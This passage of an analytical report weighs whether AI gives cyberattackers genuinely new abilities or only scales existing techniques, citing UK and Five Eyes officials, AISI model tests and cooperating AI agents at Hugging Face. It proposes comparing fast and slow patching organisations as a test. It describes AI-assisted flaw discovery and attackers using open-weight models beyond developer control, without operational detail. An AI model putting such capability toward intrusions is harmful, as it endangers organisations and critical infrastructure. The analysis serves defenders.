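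Officials disagree, sometimes with their own colleagues, about what AI changes. Horne says the danger has grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. In its annual review, the NCSC judges that attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and expand existing techniques than to find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA's account of American incidents supports Horne's view.

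The Five Eyes agencies and Haigh lean towards the view that AI changes what attackers can do. The agencies expected previously unknown flaws to emerge, and Haigh's post described a step change in capability, not just in speed. Horne himself signed the Five Eyes statement. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt come closest to applying this view to coordination. They judged that the agents at Hugging Face achieved things together that one agent probably couldn't.

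The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. An attacker who can check ten thousand organisations for a ten-year-old flaw can do something new, even if each intrusion is routine. But the two views have different consequences for responders. If Horne is right, organisations can prevent most of the extra cases by repairing known weaknesses, and the surge should ease as they do. Attackers would also have little need for agents that cooperate, because separate agents can exploit simple weaknesses. If AI gives attackers new abilities, organisations with well-maintained systems will be breached too, and responders will permanently need more capacity.

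Researchers could test Horne's view by comparing organisations that install updates quickly with similar ones that don't. If the view is right, the slower group should suffer a growing share of intrusions as AI-driven attacks spread. If the two groups' intrusion rates converge instead, attackers are probably finding ways into well-maintained systems. Investigators could also track how often intruders use previously unknown flaws, though they would probably miss some cases.

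The attacks reported so far support Horne's view, and the Zero Energy results the other. Both views could be right for now, because most attackers don't have the models that AISI tested. Both can also apply to the same case, as they did when attackers quickly exploited the old PHP flaws that AI had helped find. The comparison between fast and slow updaters will be most informative once open-weight models match GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities, because attackers will then be able to use them without a developer's permission.
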